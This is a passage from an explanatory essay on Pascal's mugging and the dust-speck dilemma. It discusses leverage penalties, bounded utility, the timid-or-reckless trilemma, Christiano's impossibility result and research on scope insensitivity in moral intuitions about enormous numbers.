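The mugger can reply that if seeing the sky open would convince you, and the sight is evidence of at most 10^(10^26) to 1, then your prior must already be at least about 10^-(10^26). Multiplied by 3^^^3 lives, the mugger argues, that is ample reason to pay now. Yudkowsky admitted that refusing was logically incoherent, but thought this acceptable for a mind with limited computing power, which can discover that it set a prior wrongly only when the evidence arrives. He had no exact rule for when an AI should reconsider its prior in this way. He also worried that his combined penalty might have absurd consequences in puzzles about what people can infer from their own existence. He first called the problem "semi-open" and later "wide-open".

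In *Pascal's Muggle Pays*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2017) dismissed the leverage penalty as "a crude hack" and argued instead from the effects of a policy of paying. Robbers carry guns because people pay robbers who have guns, he reasoned, and if people also paid robbers who pointed bananas, robbers would carry bananas. He concluded that the right policy is to refuse bare claims but pay a mugger who can make the sky open, since anyone who can do that has easier ways to get five dollars. A commenter objected that the costs of attracting false muggers all fall in the ordinary world, and that even a minute chance of saving 3^^^3 lives outweighs them. A reply appealed to the effects of the same policy in other worlds, but conceded that the probability of a genuine mugger has to start out extremely low, which is much of what the leverage penalty was meant to ensure.

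### Putting a limit on utility

The other repair leaves the prior alone and limits how much any outcome can matter, like the limit on summed specks in the previous section. One simple formula for the utility of saving N lives is

U(N) = B × N / (N + B)

where B is the limit. With B = 10^12, a trillion, saving a thousand lives is worth almost exactly a thousand times as much as saving one. Saving a trillion is worth half the maximum, and 3^^^3 lives are worth just under a trillion.

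If utility is bounded at the value of 10^12 lives and the mugger has a 10^-20 chance of being honest, his offer is worth at most 10^-20 × 10^12 = 10^-8 of a life. Paying five dollars for it would mean spending at least $500 million per life. Adding arrows doesn't raise this limit. One commenter restated the threat as 3^^^^3 units of disutility to avoid objections about how many people could exist, but under bounded utility no outcome is that bad. The bound also ensures that every sum of expected utilities converges.

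The limit has to be fairly low, though. With B = 10^30, the same offer could be worth up to ten billion lives, and the agent would pay. Nothing about morality seems to make a trillion the correct limit, and a limit chosen because it gives the right answer to the mugging can be criticized as a hack, just as the leverage penalty can.

Another commenter on the 2007 post argued that utility can be bounded without losing anything, because any positive utility f can be replaced by f/(f + 1), which stays below 1 and ranks outcomes in the same order. The replacement preserves choices between certain outcomes, but it can reverse choices between gambles. On the original scale, a 1% chance of an outcome worth 1,000 has an expected utility of 10, so it beats a certain outcome worth 2. On the new scale, the gamble loses because its expected utility is about 0.01, while the certain outcome is worth about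 0.67.

The main drawback of bounded utility appears when the stakes are large and the odds are good. Suppose the agent with a trillion-life limit can save 10^15 lives for certain, which has a utility of about 0.999 × 10^12. A 99.8% chance of saving 3^^^3 lives has an expected utility of about 0.998 × 10^12, so the agent turns it down. It gives up almost all of 3^^^3 lives to avoid a one-in-five-hundred risk, and adding more arrows to the number would not change its choice.

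### Timid or reckless

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that some drawback of this kind is unavoidable. In its story, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a 99.9% chance of ten years, then keeps offering trades that each multiply the number of years by ten and cut the probability by a tenth of a percent. The person accepts 50,000 trades and dies that night, holding a ticket that had a less than 10^-21 chance of giving 10^50,000 years.

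A theory is *reckless* if it ranks an arbitrarily small chance of some large enough finite payoff above any certain good, however large. It is *timid* if there are cases in which no increase in the payoff can make up for a slight drop in its probability. A theory that isn't timid ranks each ticket in a chain of trades like the devil's above the one before it, so if "better than" is transitive, the last ticket is better than the first. Every theory is therefore timid, reckless or non-transitive. An agent that values each extra year equally takes all 50,000 trades. One that uses the formula above, with years in place of lives, stops after fifteen, with a 98.5% chance of 10^15 years.

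Timidity can also make faraway events decisive, and bounded utility can then recommend the kind of long shot it was meant to stop people from betting on. Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia whose historians can't rule out that earlier generations faked the records of a happy past. Suppose the trillion limit applies to all the good lives ever lived, and the records show 10^15 of them. One more life then adds only a millionth of what it would add to an empty history. If there is a one in 100,000 chance that the past was nearly empty, a project that saves one person only if the records are false is worth about ten times as much as one that saves a person only if they are true.

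Beckstead and Thomas find a limit on how bad an outcome can be even harder to accept than a limit on how good it can be, because extra years of misery don't seem to matter less as they add up. The original mugger threatens deaths, so an agent needs a limit on badness to refuse him.

Ignoring probabilities below some threshold is no easier, because any outcome can be divided into many slightly different versions, each too improbable to count. Beckstead and Thomas avoid this problem by ignoring only the extreme ends of the range of outcomes, except to break ties. But then creating 10^80 lives with a probability just below the threshold is no better than creating one life with a probability just above it.

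Reckless theories face a problem of consistency, and Paul Christiano gave a short proof of a closely related result in *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* (2022). Imagine an endless series of prizes, each more than twice as good as the last, so that a 50% chance of the next prize always beats having the current one for certain. Now take this lottery:

```
1/2 nothing, 1/4 prize 1, 1/8 prize 2, 1/16 prize 3, ...
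```

If we replace each outcome with a 50% chance of the next prize and a 50% chance of nothing, counting prize 1 as the next prize after nothing, every outcome improves, so the lottery as a whole should be better. The chance of nothing is now 1/2, the chance of prize 1 is 1/4, the chance of prize 2 is 1/8, and so on. These are the same probabilities as in the original lottery, so the lottery would have to be better than itself.

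The argument requires only the endless series of prizes and a *dominance* principle, that improving every part of a lottery improves the whole. It doesn't assume expected utility, or even transitivity. Christiano showed that if there are also arbitrarily bad outcomes, an even weaker dominance principle fails. He thought that giving up unbounded utility was by far the easiest solution, but noted that people may not be free to choose what they care about. For someone who does have unbounded preferences, he suggested no longer basing decisions on probabilities.

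One reply is that the infinite lottery causes the trouble, not unbounded utility itself. If enormous payoffs are always improbable enough, as under a combined leverage and complexity penalty, no such lottery comes up. Christiano answered that a realistic agent who thinks unbounded utilities are possible should assign some probability to facing a lottery with infinite expected utility, and that even a tiny probability makes the expected utility of every decision infinite. An agent can avoid this only with a prior that assigns such lotteries zero probability, and it could then never learn that the prior was wrong.

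*Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), a blog post responding to Beckstead and Thomas, rejects the demand for a general rule. It treats decision theory as a tool that breaks when values are huge, and argues that people can put it aside without being irrational, as they did for most of history. Yudkowsky similarly wrote in 2007 that he would sooner question his grasp of "rationality" than pay the mugger. But an AI that maximises expected utility can't set the calculation aside unless its designers give it a rule for when to do so. If that rule ranks uncertain prospects, it will also be timid, reckless or non-transitive.

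## Whether numbers this large inform intuition or defeat it

Many people feel sure that the dust specks are the lesser evil, no matter how many people get one. How much weight that feeling deserves depends on whether anyone can react to 3^^^3 itself, or only to a smaller number they imagine in its place.

In *The "Intuitions" Behind "Utilitarianism"*, Yudkowsky argued that people who prefer the specks misjudge the scale. He thought that moral arguments can rest only on intuitions, and that even the basic rules of logic are intuitions that survive reflection. But he distrusted first impressions about quantities, because "the brain doesn't goddamn multiply". As evidence, he cited research on *scope insensitivity*, the finding that people's valuations change little when the quantity at stake changes greatly.

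### Birds, lakes and sick children

One of Yudkowsky's examples was that people would pay only 28% more to protect all 57 wilderness areas in Ontario than to protect one. The areas are in four western US states, not Ontario. Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade's *An Analysis of Dollar Responses to Public Issues* (1999) traces the figure to a 1993 survey of those states' residents by Daniel McFadden and Gregory Leonard. The mention of Ontario comes from an earlier study, in which Toronto residents would pay only a little more to clean up all the province's polluted lakes than to clean up those in one region. Yudkowsky had described both studies correctly in his 2007 post *Scope Insensitivity*.

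In the best-known experiment, William Desvousges and colleagues told different groups that 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migrating birds drown in oil ponds each year, and asked what they would pay for nets to prevent it. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. Kahneman and his co-authors explain this as *valuation by prototype*: people picture one exhausted bird with oil on its feathers, and their feeling about that picture largely determines what they would pay, whatever the number of birds.

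A reader of Yudkowsky's 2007 post objected that people have limited money. Someone who would pay $100 to save ten swans can't pay a million dollars to save 100,000. That explains why nobody offered $8,000 for the largest group of birds, but not why the offers hardly rose with the number of birds.

Another criticism concerns who paid for the research. Governments can use such surveys to put a price on environmental damage, so oil companies had an interest in discrediting them. The economist Richard Carson, who defends the surveys, noted in *Contingent Valuation Surveys* that a 1993 book of criticisms collected research sponsored by Exxon, and that Kahneman, McFadden and Desvousges had testified for oil and chemical companies. The wilderness study appeared in that book. But in a survey that Carson himself reported with Robert Mitchell, people also responded to the size of a risk far less than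 in proportion. When the risk from chlorinated drinking water was 600 times as great, they would pay about four times as much to reduce it, $15.23 instead of $3.78.

Yudkowsky's most striking example was that one sick child attracts more money than eight. It comes from Kogut and Ritov (2005), in *The "Identified Victim" Effect*, who asked 247 Israeli students what they would give towards a life-saving drug. The drug cost 1.5 million shekels, about $300,000, whether it would save one child or eight. The students' average offers, in shekels, depended on what they knew about the children:

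| Details given | One child | Eight children |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.17 | 44.11 |
| Age | 26.45 | 46.97 |
| Age and name | 73.19 | 44.74 |
| Age, name and picture | 83.90 | 43.48 |

The single child came out clearly ahead only when students saw a picture. With all conditions combined, the number of children made no significant difference.

Yudkowsky thought it absurd to read a moral truth into this result, because if seven other children made one child's life less valuable, the billions of children elsewhere would already have done so. He also pointed out that someone who pays the same to save 5,000 lives as to save 50,000 can end up saving fewer people for the same money. Five payments of $20, each saving 5,000 people, save 25,000, while a single payment of $100 could have saved 50,000. Anyone who wants more people to live therefore has a reason to correct their first impression.

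Later research has given little support to the single child's advantage. A 2016 meta-analysis by Lee and Feeley, covering 41 results, found only a weak tendency to give more to identified victims, with a correlation of 0.05. A later replication of another experiment from the 2005 paper asked 1,835 Americans to imagine giving away up to five dollars. A picture no longer raised donations to a single child. But participants didn't give more to eight children than to one either, so they still neglected numbers even though they no longer favored the single child.

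People respond to numbers better when they see both options. In *The singularity effect of identified victims in separate and joint evaluations* (Kogut and Ritov, 2005), students who had just earned 20 shekels gave an average of 10.7 to one pictured child, while others gave 5.0 to a pictured group of eight. When participants had to choose between the child and the group, they favored the group. Similarly, in *Efficient Kill–Save Ratios Ease Up the Cognitive Demands on Counterintuitive Moral Utilitarianism* (Trémolière and Bonnefon, 2014), participants given hypothetical dilemmas were more willing to kill one person to save hundreds than to save a handful, even under time pressure. But both sides of that choice involve deaths, so it doesn't test whether trivial harms add up to a great one.

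The dust-speck dilemma shows readers both options at once, so scope insensitivity may distort their answers less than it distorts answers to a donation survey. But readers compare specks with torture, not 3^^^3 specks with, say, a million specks, so the choice doesn't help them feel how large the number is.

Readers may similarly neglect the duration of the torture. Kahneman and his co-authors describe experiments in which people sat through unpleasant films or loud noise, or held a hand in cold water, and then judged the experience mainly by a typical moment, giving little weight to how long it lasted. A reader who pictures one terrible moment of torture may not feel much difference between five years and fifty. Correcting for this makes the torture seem worse too, but only by an ordinary factor, which is negligible next to 3^^^3.

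### What people picture instead

In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky admitted that he had been naive in 2007 about putting such notation in a blog post. He had several times seen someone online give the number of dust specks as a "billion", as if every incomprehensibly large number were a billion. By the estimate given earlier, it takes about 8 × 10^15 specks to match the torture, which is eight million times a billion. Someone who reads 3^^^3 as a billion could therefore add up the harms as Yudkowsky recommends and still choose the specks.

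Even a billion is hard to picture. *Estimating Large Numbers* (Landy, Silbert and Goldin, 2013) reports an experiment in which American adults placed numbers on a line from a thousand to a billion. On a line a metre long, a million belongs about a millimetre from the left end. Roughly half the participants spaced the numbers correctly, but most of the others put a million near the middle, as if a thousand, a million and a billion were evenly spaced. On a line from zero to 3^^^3, a million, a billion and a googolplex would all sit at the left end, too close together for any instrument to separate.

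Even if intuition responds only to the logarithm of a number, 3^^^3 should still feel enormous, because taking its logarithm barely shrinks it. In the bird study, a hundredfold increase added $8 to the average offer, or about $4 for each factor of ten. At that rate, the offer for saving 3^^^3 birds would be nearly twice as many dollars as a tower of 7,625,597,484,986 threes. Anyone who feels that 3^^^3 specks are a small matter has therefore stopped responding to the number. They may have failed to grasp it, or they may have considered it and concluded that the total badness of specks has a limit. The feeling is the same in both cases, so it can't show which explanation is right.

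Two philosophers made a similar point about the *repugnant conclusion*, the claim that an enormous population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one with excellent lives. John Broome, in *Weighing Lives* (2004), held that no one, however good a philosopher, has trustworthy intuitions about even tens of billions of people. Michael Huemer, in *In Defence of Repugnance* (2008), added that people misjudge the effect of repeating a small quantity many times, and defended the conclusion by argument rather than intuition. Their point counts against a confident preference for the specks. Cutting the number to 8 × 10^15 would not make intuitions about the dilemma trustworthy either, since that is still hundreds of thousands of times larger than Broome's tens of billions.

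### Distrusting both answers

One of the first commenters on the 2007 post was torn between thinking that no number of specks could outweigh torture and thinking that enough repetitions of any small harm could add up to a harm of any size. Human moral faculties did not develop to deal with numbers like 3^^^3, so the commenter distrusted any answer that seemed obvious, including the one reached by adding up the harms.

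This is a serious difficulty for Yudkowsky, who accepted that his principles rest on intuitions too. He can reply that people often reason reliably about things they can't picture. Another commenter noted that mathematicians do this with infinity all the time, but still preferred infinitely many people getting specks to one person being tortured. A proof that every whole number has some property applies to 3^^^3 as surely as to 3. But such a proof starts from agreed definitions of the whole numbers. An argument about 3^^^3 people also needs premises that hold at that scale, and no agreed definition settles how harms to different people combine.

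A principle that is supposed to hold for every quantity must hold for 3^^^3. This applies to both "harms add up without limit" and "no number of specks is as bad as torture", so neither side can dismiss the number as too large to consider. But to test either principle, people need a judgment they trust more than the principle itself. A gut reaction to 3^^^3 can't provide one, so they have to use smaller cases and check that their judgments about them are consistent.

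Spectrum arguments work in this way, but they don't avoid the problem entirely. In the hot-water version, most people can judge the first steps. The last steps involve about 10^18,000 victims, and nobody can picture a hundredfold increase from there. The reader has to assume that the same pattern continues, and someone who puts a limit on the total denies that it does.

Yudkowsky also made the bolder claim that with a number like 3^^^3, people can ignore the details of the event and ask only whether it is good or bad. This claim can't persuade someone who rejects the multiplication, because it depends on the multiplication being valid.

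A commenter in a later discussion thought that explicit principles were the wrong tool. People recognise cats instantly but can't write down how they do it, and a rule such as "vertical pupils mean a cat" will include some lizards and miss a cat with its eyes closed. The commenter saw utilitarianism as a rule of the same kind. The comparison is a good reason to trust practised judgement over a crude rule in familiar cases. That reason doesn't extend to 3^^^3 victims, because people learn to recognise cats by seeing them, and nobody has experience of harm on that scale.

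### Too many people for any universe

Some commenters rejected the dilemma because it could never happen. One asked why it deserved more attention than a choice between killing Santa Claus and the Easter Bunny. Another argued that a utility function only has to work in "This World", where 3^^^3 people are impossible. Someone replied that a function that fails for extreme values only approximates what a person really values. The commenter agreed, but said an approximation accurate to a few figures is enough for an ape brain that never expects to affect more than a few billion people.

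That is a reasonable policy for everyday decisions, though it leaves open which principle is being approximated. It works less well against the mugger, who claims to come from outside this world. The size of our universe doesn't show that he is lying about another one. To dismiss him on this ground alone, a person would have to be completely certain that no larger world exists.

A related objection is that nearly all of the 3^^^3 people would have to be duplicates. One commenter thought that if an argument left this out, the rest of it deserved little trust.

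Others replied that if exact duplicates don't count, morality becomes strange in a large universe. Some cosmological theories imply that space is infinite and that every possible state of a human brain occurs somewhere. Torturing someone on Earth would then add nothing bad, because an exact copy of the victim is already suffering elsewhere. Very few people accept that. But the commenter pointed out that counting duplicates is awkward too, because a conscious robot built with thicker wires, or with spare circuits doing the same work, might then count as more than one person.

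### Whether the thought experiments need the number

The dust-speck dilemma doesn't need 3^^^3, because if harms add up, far fewer specks would outweigh the torture. Using such a large number avoids arguments over estimates, but it also raises questions about duplicate minds and impossible universes, which are irrelevant to whether small harms add up.

One commenter suggested testing the principle on a scale that people can imagine, by comparing 36,000 people who get one speck each with one person who gets all 36,000, at ten a second for an hour. The commenter preferred to spread the specks out. Someone who adds up harms can agree, because the thousandth speck in a sore eye hurts more than the first. The same commenter asked how severely to punish a spammer, who annoys a great many people very slightly. Such cases are easier to judge, but they don't test whether trivial harms can outweigh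 a life of agony, because that takes either a very large number of harms or a much milder agony.

Pascal's mugging needs an enormous number, one built by at least two exponentiations, because a complexity penalty can offset anything smaller. People can't picture such a number, but that doesn't matter here because Yudkowsky was worried about a machine that would not confuse 3^^^^3 with a billion.

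Yudkowsky sided with the calculation about the specks and with intuition about the mugging. He had some reason to treat them differently, since the sum of expected utilities in the mugging may not converge, whereas the badness of one speck times 3^^^3 is a definite amount. Still, anyone who rejects a premise because it leads to an unacceptable result at 3^^^^3 has to let someone who prefers the specks to the torture reject a premise on the same grounds at 3^^^3.
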